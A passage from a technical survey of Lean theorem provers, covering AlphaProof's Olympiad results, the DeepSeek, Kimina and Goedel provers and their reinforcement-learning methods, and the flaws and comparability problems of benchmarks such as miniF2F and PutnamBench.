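If the trained prover can't solve a competition problem however long it searches, AlphaProof runs the training loop again for that problem alone. A language model writes many variants of the problem, the prover attempts them, and AlphaProof updates the network with every success before the prover tries the original again.

The first problem of the 2024 Olympiad shows how variants can help. It asks for all real numbers α such that, for every positive whole number n, the sum

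```
⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋
```

is a multiple of n, where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down to a whole number. The answer is the even integers. One natural variant assumes that α is a whole number. The rounding then disappears, the sum is α · n(n + 1)/2, and taking n = 2 already rules out odd values. Another variant asks only for a proof that α = 2 works. Neither solves the problem, but both give the network practice with the same sums and the same lemmas.

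This resembles Lample and colleagues' online training, which also used the statements under test. It is legitimate for someone who wants to prove one particular theorem, but the success rates measure something different from those of a prover that stays fixed. Kripner and Straka put the computation at 500 days on one TPU, Google's AI chip, for each problem. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ordinary AlphaProof search takes about 27.5 TPU-hours and costs about $60. At the same hourly price, training on one problem would cost about $26,000.

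### The 2024 Olympiad

AlphaProof entered the Olympiad together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system that does not use Lean:

| Problem | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | algebra | AlphaProof |
| 2 | number theory | AlphaProof |
| 3 | combinatorics | unsolved |
| 4 | geometry | AlphaGeometry 2, in 19 seconds |
| 5 | combinatorics | unsolved |
| 6 | algebra | AlphaProof |

Only five human contestants solved problem 6. Each problem is worth seven points, and the graders, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, gave all four solutions full marks. The total of 28 out of 42 was one point short of a gold medal.

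AlphaProof's conditions were easier than a contestant's in two ways. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the system had no time limit. It took up to three days on a problem, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. In *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024), a discussion that a member of the AlphaProof team started on the Lean community's forum, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard joked that the students would also have solved far more with three days.

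Four of the six problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, and a formal statement has to contain that answer before anyone can prove it. Nobody gave the system these answers. According to a passage from the *Nature* paper that Oliver Tacmon quotes in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro, with access to Python, suggested hundreds of candidates. The correct answer was among them for all four problems, including problem 5, which AlphaProof then failed to prove. Trying to disprove statements also helps here, because it can eliminate wrong candidates.

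The proofs were correct but odd. Floris van Doorn noticed that the solution to problem 2 begins with an induction on 12, written as 10 + 2. The base case contains all of the substantive argument, and the induction step is trivial. Kim Morrison took this as a sign that AlphaProof had learned mainly by playing against Lean and much less from human proofs.

A year later, Google DeepMind reached a gold-medal score, 35 out of 42, with a version of Gemini that wrote its solutions in ordinary language. Participants in *gdm claims gold medal* (Thaman, 2025) noted that it did not use Lean. This level of mathematics therefore did not require formal search, although human graders had to check the results. *Aristotle* (2025) reports gold-medal-level performance on the same problems with a system that combines informal reasoning, which proposes lemmas, and proof search in Lean.

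### How much the search contributes

AlphaProof combines tree search with reinforcement learning, and researchers disagree about how much the tree search matters. After the 2024 announcement, Polu wrote that he had tried hard to make MCTS work but had never convinced himself that it beat simple expert iteration. Jason Rute replied that MCTS is both a way to search and a way to learn. He was not sure it was the best search, but thought it learned much faster than expert iteration, and cited experiments by Lample and colleagues. Later work on BFS-Prover supports part of Polu's view. Its developers argue that best-first search can do better than MCTS when the policy is a large pretrained model and there is no trained value function. They did not test a search that, like AlphaProof's, handles goals separately and uses a learned value function.

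In the clearest experiment on AlphaProof itself, Tsoukalas and colleagues at Google DeepMind built agents in which Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a Lean proof with gaps and can pass the gaps to AlphaProof. In one run, AlphaProof proved three of the four lemmas the agent had sketched. The agent broke the fourth into smaller lemmas, and AlphaProof then proved everything that remained.

Their most elaborate agent solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They then tried simpler systems on the same nine:

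| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| AlphaProof alone, searching without an agent | 0 of 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with the Lean compiler, without AlphaProof | 9 of 9 |
| Smaller Gemini models with the Lean compiler | 0 of 9 |

Success depended on the strong language model, since neither AlphaProof nor a weaker model in the same loop solved any problems. The comparison did not include test-time training, which might have helped AlphaProof. Access to AlphaProof made the basic agent cheaper on two of the six problems that Tsoukalas and colleagues analyse in detail, and hardly changed the results on the other four. They had chosen the elaborate agent because simple loops did poorly on competition problems, and they attribute the reversal largely to improvements in language models since then.

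### What a small prover can do

DeepMind released neither AlphaProof's code nor its training data, and Meta's prover had no usable public version either. Kripner and Straka built NanoProof so that others could study this type of prover. They trained its network of a billion parameters from scratch and published everything needed to repeat the work. Their account of the computation shows how different the two projects are:

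| Stage | AlphaProof | NanoProof |
|---|---|---|
| Training before reinforcement learning | 10 TPU-days | 16.3 hours on four A100 graphics cards |
| Translating problems into Lean | 100,000 TPU-days | none; used 96,967 public statements |
| Reinforcement learning | 80,000 TPU-days | 45 hours on four AMD MI250 accelerators |
| Training at test time | 500 TPU-days per problem | none |

AlphaProof used more computation to translate problems than to learn to prove them. NanoProof used statements that another group had already translated, so its total understates the computation needed to start from scratch. Kripner and Straka estimate that AlphaProof, including its test-time training on 244 problems, used about 63,000 times as much computation as NanoProof. Without the translation, the factor is about 42,000. These figures are rough and based on the nominal speed of the chips.

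NanoProof proved 50.8% of the miniF2F test problems with 16 attempts per problem, each a search of 512 steps. It scored higher than HyperTree Proof Search with about a ninetieth of the computation. NanoProof reproduces AlphaProof's method but not its main result, because it is not good enough for Olympiad problems.

Its developers could run only one real ablation, on repeated suggestions. When a model samples six tactics, several are often identical, and in one run these duplicates reduced the choice of tactics at 32% of the states. Limiting how many suggestions could begin with the same token raised the validation score by 2.0 percentage points in searches of only 16 steps. Kripner and Straka did not measure what the AND–OR tree or the removal of circular steps contributed.

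Wang and colleagues' Reaper-1 is not much bigger than NanoProof, at 1.7 billion parameters, but it proved far more of the same problems, 79.9% with 32 attempts each. Its reinforcement learning took the equivalent of 60 days on one A100 card, roughly four times NanoProof's entire budget by Kripner and Straka's conversion. That figure excludes the pretraining of Qwen3, the language model Reaper-1 started from. Reaper-1 also gets its lemmas from a separate retriever with 8 billion parameters. Its searches were longer, at 8,192 steps, so it could spend 32 times as many steps on each problem as NanoProof. The two results therefore don't show which design is better.

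Wang and colleagues also found that, as reinforcement learning progressed, Reaper-1 used fewer tactics per proof and more often stated an intermediate claim before proving it. The individual tactics became longer, combining several operations and calls to automatic solvers. Part of the apparent gain in efficiency therefore comes from moving work from the search into Lean. A reward based on the number of tactics encourages this, because a complicated tactic counts the same as a simple one.

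Small search-based provers still trail the best systems that write a whole proof at once. Wang and colleagues list one such system, the 4-billion-parameter Pythagoras-Prover, at 86.1% on miniF2F, also with 32 attempts. But each Reaper-1 attempt is a complete search, while a whole-proof system's attempt is a single piece of text, so the same number of attempts can take very different amounts of computation. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question which approach would do better with the same computing budget.

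## DeepSeek-Prover and its successors: writing whole proofs and learning from the checker

Unlike AlphaProof, many provers write a whole proof before submitting it to Lean, without seeing the proof states along the way. Kripner and Straka trace this approach to Baldur, a system from 2023. The approach is attractive mainly because any language model can use it, without a search program or specially prepared proof states. Between May 2024 and April 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published three papers on whole-proof generation in Lean. It also released its models, and other groups have built on them.

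### Eight million synthetic proofs

The first paper, *DeepSeek-Prover* (Xin, Guo and colleagues, 2024), is mainly about training data. Xin, Guo and colleagues collected 869,659 school and undergraduate problems from the web, mostly in algebra and number theory, and used a model with 7 billion parameters to translate them into Lean. They trained this model on formal statements from Mathlib paired with GPT-4's descriptions of them in ordinary language.

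Many of the translations were useless. Some were too easy, so the model graded every statement from "excellent" to "poor", and the team dropped the two lowest grades. Others had contradictory assumptions, from which anything follows. One assumed that z² = −1 for every complex number z. To find these, the team replaced each statement's conclusion with `False` and ran the prover on the result. If the prover found a proof, the assumptions were contradictory, and the team discarded the statement. The two filters left 712,073 statements.

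At least 20% of the statements that passed the filters were still false. As in AlphaProof, the prover therefore worked on each statement and its negation at the same time and stopped once it had proved either. The team then trained the model on the accepted proofs and repeated the process with the improved model. This produced about 8 million formal statements with proofs.

Some trivial statements got through. One example in the paper has the form "there is a k such that, if f(k) = X, then …". Any k for which f(k) is not X makes this true, whatever comes after "then". Two automatic tactics prove it, yet Xin and colleagues describe the translation as faithful. A prover learns little from a correct proof of such a statement.

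With 64 attempts per problem, DeepSeek-Prover proved 46.3% of the miniF2F test problems and GPT-4 proved 23.0%. In comparisons of training sets, which allowed 128 attempts, the starting model proved 27.5%, a version trained on Mathlib's proofs 31.2%, and a version trained on synthetic proofs 42.6%. But the synthetic set had 13 times as many tokens as the Mathlib set, so its advantage may come from size alone. With equal amounts of training data, proofs of highly graded statements gave 42.6% and proofs of poorly graded ones 38.1%, so the grading helped. Increasing the number of synthetic proofs from 100,000 to all 8 million raised the result only from 37.7% to 40.2%.

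### Learning from a group of attempts

Training on accepted proofs makes no use of the failures. Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, added a stage of reinforcement learning that does. For each theorem, the model writes a group of 32 proofs. Lean checks them, and each proof gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each proof with the rest of its group:

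```
advantage  =  (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation
```

Training makes a proof's tokens more probable if the proof's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the more these probabilities change. Older algorithms need a second neural network to estimate the expected reward, but GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts and one succeeds. The mean reward is 1/8 = 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.3307.

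```
the success      (1 − 0.125) / 0.3307   ≈    2.65
each failure     (0 − 0.125) / 0.3307   ≈   −0.38
```

The single success gets seven times as strong a push as each failure. If seven of the eight had succeeded, each success would get 0.38 and the one failure −2.65. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that theorem. (The standard deviation is also zero in these cases, so programs add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.)

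The choice of theorems therefore matters. If a model proves a theorem in 1% of its attempts, a group of 32 attempts will contain no success 72% of the time. Xin and colleagues kept only the theorems that their model proved some of the time, about 4,500.

A lucky success could still change the model too much, so GRPO limits each update. In simplified form, training makes this quantity large:

```
min( ρ · A ,  clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )  −  β · D
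```

A is the advantage, and ρ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, this term stops rewarding increases in the probability of a token from a successful proof once that probability has risen by 20%. D measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and β (0.02 here) sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement.

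Most of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5's improvement came from fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning. With 128 attempts per problem on miniF2F, the base model proved 29.7% of the problems, the fine-tuned model 50.4%, and the model after reinforcement learning 51.6%. With 102,400 attempts per problem, reinforcement learning raised the score from 57.4% to 60.2%. Xin and colleagues take this larger gain as a sign that the model had acquired new abilities and was not just finding its old solutions sooner, but the gain is only about seven problems.

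### Restarting at the first error

A proof that fails near the end may be mostly right. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 has a way to keep the good part. When Lean reports an error, the program deletes the proof from that point on, adds the current proof state as a comment, and has the model write the rest again. Suppose that in the proof of `0 + n = n` the model gets the name of the induction hypothesis wrong and writes `rw [hk]`. It would then continue from this text:

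```
theorem left_zero (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih =>
    show (0 + k) + 1 = k + 1
    /- tactic state:
       k : Nat
       ih : 0 + k = k
       ⊢ 0 + k + 1 = k + 1 -/
```

The model's input now contains the right name. To prepare the model for such input, the team had inserted proof states in the same format into the training proofs.

The mistake that causes an error may come earlier in the proof, for example in an induction on the wrong variable. The program can therefore restart from any step that Lean has accepted, and it uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose one. An attempt earns a reward if it reaches a proof state that the search has not reached before, because almost every attempt fails and a reward for success alone would give the search little guidance.

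With 102,400 generated texts per problem, this search proved 62.7% of the problems, compared with 60.2% for independent attempts. Removing either the reward for new states or the comments that show the proof state lowered the score to 61.1%. Restarting thus proves a few more problems when a very large number of texts is generated. DeepSeek's next prover got far better results with plain whole-proof generation.

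### Lemmas left as `sorry`

By early 2025, general-purpose models could often plan a proof that they couldn't write out in Lean. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, used this to make training data. They had DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, think about a theorem in ordinary language and then write a Lean sketch in which every intermediate claim ends in `sorry`. A sketch for a simple inequality could look like this:

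```
theorem mean_bound (a b : ℝ) : a * b ≤ (a ^ 2 + b ^ 2) / 2 := by
  have h₁ : 0 ≤ (a - b) ^ 2 := by sorry
  have h₂ : 2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by sorry
  linarith
```

A smaller model with 7 billion parameters then tries to replace each `sorry` with a proof. It gets each claim as a separate theorem, with the earlier claims as assumptions. This makes `h₂` much easier to prove, because it follows from `h₁` by multiplying out the square. Once the small model has proved every claim, the program combines the pieces into a complete proof.

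Ren and colleagues looked for theorems that the small model couldn't prove in one go but could prove in pieces. They joined each assembled proof to the reasoning that DeepSeek-V3 had written for it. Only a few hundred examples resulted, but they were enough to show a model how to reason about a problem before writing the Lean proof. The individual claims also became training exercises, some with the earlier claims as assumptions and some without.

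The final model has 671 billion parameters. After fine-tuning it, the team trained it by reinforcement learning with GRPO, using batches of 256 theorems, with 32 attempts at each. The model often left lemmas it had just planned out of its proofs, so the team penalized this early in training. Ren and colleagues report that the penalty improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need many steps.

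With 32 attempts per problem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 82.4% of the miniF2F test problems when it reasoned before writing the proof, and 73.8% when it wrote the proof directly. Reasoning makes each attempt about nine times as long, but 32 attempts with reasoning did better than 8,192 without it (78.3%), at about a thirtieth of the total length. Reasoning doesn't account for all of the difference, because only the reasoning mode had an extra stage of reinforcement learning.

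The paper also reports that DeepSeek-V3 and the small prover together solved 90.2% of the miniF2F validation problems, nearly as many as the large model. Those problems were part of the training curriculum, so this figure is weak evidence of how the pair would do on new ones.

On PutnamBench, a collection of past Putnam competition problems, the large model proved 49 of 658 with 1,024 attempts at each (a later paper reports 47). Whole-proof models could by then manage school competition problems but still failed on most university-level ones.

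### Reasoning before the proof

Kimina-Prover, from the Numina and Kimi teams, appeared in the same month and also reasons at length before writing a proof. *Kimina-Prover Preview* reports that the model was trained by reinforcement learning, starting from Qwen2.5-72B, an open general-purpose model. According to *GDEPO* (2026), the training mixes informal and formal reasoning in a fixed format and discards attempts that don't follow it.

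DeepSeek made its first examples of reasoning by starting with a plan in ordinary language and turning it into a formal proof, which requires a prover that can fill in the plan. According to Ren and colleagues, the Kimina team instead started with finished formal proofs and their informal versions, and had a general-purpose model reconstruct the thinking that could have led to them. This method requires a supply of finished proofs.

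With 32 attempts per problem, the preview version of Kimina-Prover proved 68.9% of the miniF2F problems, well below DeepSeek-Prover-V2. A later version of about the same size reached 84.0%. Reinforcement learning at test time raised this to 92.2%, but the amount of computation used is unknown.

### Repairing a failed proof

In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters to correct their own proofs. If Lean rejects a proof, the model gets the failed proof and the error messages and writes a new version. Unlike DeepSeek's restarts, this lets the model change any part of the proof, including steps that Lean accepted. During reinforcement learning, the models had to write a new proof in half of the exercises and correct a failed one in the other half.

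The larger model proved 88.1% of the miniF2F problems with 32 attempts, and 90.4% when each attempt could include two rounds of repair. Repair requires more computation, but without it the model needed 128 attempts to reach about the same score (90.5%). Based on the length limits, those 128 attempts could use up to three times as many tokens as the 32 with repair, so repair seems to be the more efficient option. Repair helped more on PutnamBench, where the number of solved problems rose from 43 to 57.

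With up to five rounds of repair and room for longer texts, the score on miniF2F rose to 92.7%. Lin and colleagues then removed the error messages, so that the model received only the information that its proof had failed, and performance fell significantly. Removing the reasoning behind the earlier attempts reduced performance less. The error messages therefore help the model beyond the benefit of another attempt.

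The team also turned failed proofs into new exercises. Lean's `extract_goal` tactic turns an unfinished goal into a separate theorem, which is usually easier than the original. The goal may be false if the attempt took a wrong turn, so they also added its negation. They had a language model write easier variants of unsolved problems and harder variants of solved ones. For reinforcement learning, they used only problems that the model solved at least once but in no more than 75% of its attempts. This excludes groups of attempts that all succeed or all fail, which provide no training signal.

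Late in training, the models became more likely to succeed on a single attempt but, as a side effect, less likely to succeed at least once in 32. As an extreme example, a model that always proves half of the problems and never the other half scores 50% whether it gets one attempt or 32. A model with a 20% chance of proving each problem scores 20% with one attempt but 99.9% with 32. Training that favours the safest solution moves a model towards the first kind of result.

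Lin and colleagues counteracted this by averaging each trained model with the model it started from, parameter by parameter:

```
final parameters  =  (1 − α) · starting parameters  +  α · trained parameters
```

α is between 0 and 1. Giving the starting model more weight lowered the success rate for single attempts, but the rate for 32 attempts was highest at an intermediate mixture. The team averaged the models after each stage of training, so reinforcement learning also began from a more varied model.

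Lin and colleagues stress that their 8-billion-parameter model beat DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which is about 80 times as large. But the smaller model's first training proofs came from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, as did many of its examples of repair, which took 144 H100 graphics cards to produce. The result shows that a small model can learn to do what a large one does, and even do it better, but not that the large one was unnecessary.

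### What the attempt budgets hide

The table gives each prover's share of the miniF2F test problems. The DeepSeek papers and Lin and colleagues are the sources.

| Prover | Parameters | 32 attempts | Largest budget listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover | 7 billion | 46.3% (64 attempts) | 50.0% (65,536) |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 7 billion | 50.0% | 60.2% (102,400) |
| Kimina-Prover Preview | 72 billion | 68.9% | 80.7% (8,192) |
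| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, small | 7 billion | 75.6% | 82.0% (8,192) |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, large | 671 billion | 82.4% | 88.9% (8,192) |
| Kimina-Prover, later version | 70 billion | 84.0% | 87.7% (1,024) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, small | 8 billion | 84.6% | 90.2% (8,192) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, large | 32 billion | 88.1% | 92.2% (8,192) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, large, with repair | 32 billion | 90.4% | 92.6% (1,024) |

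Better training helped far more than extra attempts. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 and the small version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 were built from the same base model. The small V2, which learned from the outputs of the large V2, proved 58.6% of miniF2F problems with one attempt per problem, while V1.5 needed 25,600 attempts per problem to reach 58.4%. The comparison isn't exact, because V2 writes longer texts and was tested on a version of miniF2F with some faulty statements corrected.

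Seed-Prover, a closed system from ByteDance, went further by using much more computation on each problem. It states lemmas separately from the main theorem, and later attempts can reuse the ones it has proved. Like Goedel-Prover-V2, it revises its proofs in response to Lean's feedback. Kripner and Straka list its miniF2F score as 99.6%, which leaves almost no room for improvement. On PutnamBench it solved 331 problems, while Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 86 with 184 attempts each. Lin and colleagues note that the amount of computation Seed-Prover used is unclear and probably much larger than theirs, so the difference doesn't show how much the reusable lemmas contribute. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports that its successor, Seed-Prover 1.5, solved nearly 88% of PutnamBench.

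### Rewarding individual steps

All these provers receive a single reward for the whole proof, but Lean also reports where the first error is. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, use this report to score every tactic:

```
any step of a correct proof                           1
step of a failed proof, before the first error       −0.05
step of a failed proof, from the first error on      −0.10
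```

All steps after the first error count as wrong, since the model built them on a proof that had already failed. Steps before the error get a small penalty even though Lean accepted them, because a positive score would reward the model for valid steps that don't advance the proof.

The method subtracts the group's mean reward from the step's score and adds the result to the usual advantage, but only at the step's first token. That token is normally the name of the tactic, such as `induction` or `rw`, and so decides what kind of step follows. In the group of eight with one success, the first tokens get these totals:

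```
step of the correct proof                2.65 + (1 − 0.125)       ≈   3.52
valid step of a failed proof            −0.38 + (−0.05 − 0.125)   ≈  −0.55
step from the first error on            −0.38 + (−0.10 − 0.125)   ≈  −0.60
```

The difference between valid and invalid steps is small here, but it matters more when all eight attempts fail. The ordinary advantage is then zero, which leaves only the step scores of −0.05 for valid steps and −0.10 for the rest. Although the model still sees no correct proof, it learns to avoid the failing steps more strongly than the valid ones.

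Kim and Yun tested the method on two provers with 7 billion parameters that write proofs without reasoning first. STP-Lean, which another group had trained on problems the prover itself invented, gave the better result. Before Kim and Yun's training, it proved 56.7% of the miniF2F problems with 64 attempts at each. Ordinary GRPO raised this by 1.2 points, and GRPO with step scores raised it by 2.5 points, to 59.2%. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, its score with 64 attempts stayed at about 19%. For the other prover, based on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, step scores added 0.6 points on miniF2F and 0.8 on ProofNet.

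Most changes to the details of the method lowered the score. Spreading the step score over all the tokens of a tactic reduced STP-Lean's result from 59.2% to 57.8%, and no longer counting an error against the steps after it reduced the result to 58.2%. The exact penalties mattered less. When valid and invalid steps got the same penalty, the model scored 58.7% with 64 attempts and did slightly better than the full method with 32 attempts.

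Step scores require almost no extra computation, because Lean already produces the error reports. But they improve on ordinary GRPO by only about three miniF2F problems at best, and repeated runs differ by one or two. Both provers are also far behind Goedel-Prover-V2. Kim and Yun did not test models that reason at length, which write much of their output in ordinary language that Lean can't check, so it is unclear whether step scores would improve the best current provers.

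### Specialised and general-purpose models

In 2024, a specialised model with 7 billion parameters proved twice as many miniF2F problems as GPT-4. Since then, general-purpose models have caught up, and on hard problems they have overtaken the small open provers. Claude Opus 4.6 proved ten of the twelve problems from the 2025 Putnam competition in Coq, while Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 13% of the older Putnam problems in Lean. These tests differ in nearly every respect, including the tools and the budget, but the choice of problems or proof assistant is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

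Gemini 3.1 Pro also outperformed AlphaProof on nine Erdős problems, which supports the same conclusion, but the comparison favoured Gemini because an agent built on it had already solved all nine. AlphaProof might have solved other problems.

Specialised training is still useful, however. Seed-Prover 1.5's 88% on PutnamBench is in the same range as Claude's result on the 2025 problems, though the problems again differ. The two kinds of model did not have the same computing budget in any of these comparisons.

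Many newer systems combine the two kinds of model, as DeepSeek did when it made its training data. BFS-Prover-V2, a specialised model with 32 billion parameters that searches step by step, proves 86.1% of the miniF2F problems on its own and 95.1% when Gemini 2.5 Pro plans the proof. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) describes a system that first tries Goedel-Prover-V2 on the whole theorem and splits it into smaller parts if that fails. *OpenProver* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) presents a system of language-model agents in which a planner divides the work among several workers and Lean checks the resulting proofs. The planner keeps intermediate findings in a shared store, and a person can watch and redirect the search.

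## From miniF2F to open Erdős problems: how provers are tested

The provers in the last two sections competed mainly on miniF2F, a collection of 488 problems that Kunhao Zheng, Jesse Michael Han and Stanislas Polu released in 2021. They took the problems from the American school competitions AMC and AIME, the International Mathematical Olympiad and ordinary mathematics courses, and wrote the formal statements by hand in Lean and other proof languages.

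Two harder collections followed. ProofNet, which Zhangir Azerbayev and colleagues released in 2023, contains 371 exercises from undergraduate textbooks, each in English and in Lean. PutnamBench, which George Tsoukalas and colleagues released in 2024, has grown to 672 hand-translated problems from Putnam competitions since 1962.

Each problem is a Lean theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. A system solves it by supplying a proof that Lean accepts, and there is no partial credit. Careful testers also run Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers. It checks that the system has proved exactly the original statement and used only Lean's three standard axioms.

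### Scores since 2021

*Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) collects most of the PutnamBench results in this table. The miniF2F results are for its 244 test problems.

| Test | Date | System | Budget per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 2021 | Model trained with PACT | 8 attempts | 29.2% |
| miniF2F | May 2024 | DeepSeek-Prover | 65,536 attempts | 50.0% |
| miniF2F | April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 8,192 attempts | 88.9% |
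| miniF2F | 2025 | Seed-Prover | unclear | 99.6% |
| PutnamBench | April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 1,024 attempts | 7% |
| PutnamBench | 2025 | Goedel-Prover-V2 | 184 attempts | 12.8% |
| PutnamBench | December 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5 | about $300 (outside estimate) | 86.5% |
| PutnamBench | by November 2026 | Forall | $3.52 | 100% |
| PutnamBench | November 2026 | Eureka | $0.17 | 99.7% |

Both tests are close to solved. Eureka, a public proving service, failed on only two of the 672 Putnam problems, and several other systems are reported to have solved them all. Eureka runs DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model with downloadable weights and no special training for writing proofs.

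ProofNet was much harder than miniF2F for the specialised provers that Kim and Yun trained. Ganguly and colleagues tested Eureka on eight benchmarks, which did not include ProofNet or miniF2F.

### Why scores are hard to compare

One attempt by Eureka is an agent run of up to 10,000 turns with no time limit, while one attempt by a DeepSeek prover is a single generated text. Eureka solved 85.7% of PutnamBench in its first runs, and 99.7% after the failed runs were restarted from their saved work.

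Ganguly and colleagues report costs in dollars and include failed runs, but dollar figures depend on the token prices used. They ran the model on research computers at no charge, so they priced its tokens at DeepSeek's off-peak rates. NEAR AI, another system built on a DeepSeek model, also reported $0.17 per problem, but its cost would be $0.49 at the rates used for Eureka. NEAR AI had repaired two of the formal statements, and another leaderboard entry, Mistral Prover, received proofs in ordinary language to work from.

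PutnamBench has grown from about 660 to 672 problems. Tan gives Seed-Prover 1.5's score on it as nearly 88%, while Ganguly and colleagues give 86.5%. Both figures probably describe the same 580 or so solved problems, divided by different totals.

miniF2F exists in at least five versions with different corrections, and papers often don't say which one they used. The small DeepSeek-Prover-V2 scored 75.6% with 32 attempts in DeepSeek's own test, on a partly corrected version. When Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, ran it on the original with the same number of attempts, it scored 73.4%. The version of Lean matters too. Before version 4.20, a bug let the tactic `apply?` report success without producing a checked theorem, and at least three of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's claimed proofs depended on it.

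Many formal statements also give away the answer. One AMC problem in miniF2F asks for the value of x in an equation with nested fractions. The Lean version looks like this:

```
theorem amc12b_2021_p3 (x : ℝ)
    (h : 2 + 1 / (1 + 1 / (2 + 2 / (3 + x))) = 144 / 53) :
    x = 3 / 4
```

A contestant has to find the answer, 3/4, while the prover only has to confirm it. The advantage is small here, but in some Olympiad problems finding the answer is most of the work.

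Finally, as with the Coq benchmarks, models may have seen solutions in training, because solutions to most of these problems have been on the web for years. Ospanov and colleagues suspect that two specialised models for translating statements had seen the original miniF2F problems in training, because both did worse on corrected problems than on the originals, while OpenAI's general-purpose o4-mini did better. New competitions avoid this for a while. Three systems have solved all six problems from the 2026 Olympiad, which were new to any model whose training ended before that summer.

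### Errors in the statements

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, give an example of a mistranslated problem from ProverBench, a set of 325 problems that DeepSeek released with DeepSeek-Prover-V2. The problem concerns the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. With u = y − 2x, the equation becomes u² − 3x² = 1, and the solutions come from u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. The source had swapped u and x, and the translation into Lean added another mistake:

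```
theorem general_solution (x y : ℤ) (u : ℤ) (n : ℕ) :
    x^2 + y^2 - 1 = 4 * x * y →
    x + u * √3 = (2 + √3)^n
```

The theorem doesn't define u as y − 2x or connect n to the solution, so it has to hold for every u and n. For x = 0, y = 1, u = 0 and n = 0, the equation on the left is true but the conclusion becomes 0 = 1, so no prover can solve this problem.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks and got 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with machine-checked evidence that a statement was unprovable or trivial, or that the file contained an unsound axiom. Many warnings concern Lean's conventions for arithmetic. Division by zero gives zero, and so does 2 − 3 in the natural numbers, so a formula copied from paper into Lean can change its meaning.

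Benchmark auditors can also be wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticize the Lean version of a ProofNet exercise from Sheldon Axler's linear algebra textbook for leaving out the assumption that a vector space has finite dimension, which they say the theorem needs. The omission makes the translation unfaithful, but the theorem is true without the assumption because every subspace has a complement even in infinite dimensions.

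Errors in a benchmark's statements can lower or raise a prover's score. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues repaired 20 unprovable statements, DeepSeek-Prover-V2's small model went from solving none to solving three. On miniF2F, the errors that made problems easier had a larger effect. Ospanov and colleagues corrected more than 300 of its Lean statements and made two new versions. One keeps the answers in the statements, and the other restores the original competition format, so the prover often has to find the answer or pick it from a list. The table shows results on the test problems, with 32 attempts per problem.

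| Prover | Original | Corrected | Corrected, competition form |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 50.0% | 41.0% | 38.1% |
| Kimina-Prover, small | 65.2% | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, small | 73.4% | 68.1% | 64.4% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, small | 82.0% | 74.2% | 72.5% |

The original miniF2F test set had 13 unprovable statements, and Goedel-Prover-V2 solved eight of them after they were corrected. Another 45 problems were far too easy in their original form. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 42 of these before correction and 36 after, while DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 dropped from 21 to 10. Because of the 13 unprovable statements, no prover could score above 94.7% on the original test set, so Seed-Prover's 99.6% must come from a version with corrections.

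### Filling gaps in existing proofs

People who use a prover in daily work usually want it to fill in a step of a proof they have already planned, using their own project's definitions and lemmas, rather than solve a self-contained puzzle. *FormalML* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 4,937 such steps from two Lean libraries, one on optimization methods such as gradient descent and one on probability bounds used in machine learning.

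A custom Lean tactic, `to_theorem`, extracts the steps. It runs a line of a script, records the proof state before and after, and makes a new theorem with the old goal as an assumption and the new goal as the conclusion. Longer pieces of script give harder problems. Of the 4,937 problems, 3,924 come from a single line and the rest from three or five lines. Across the whole set, 1,547 problems require citing earlier results.

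Some of the problems are very easy. In one published example, the goal is to prove 0 ≤ a · ‖x − y‖, and the assumptions include a > 0. Since a length is never negative, the proof needs little else, although the statement is full of matrices and vectors that the prover has to ignore.

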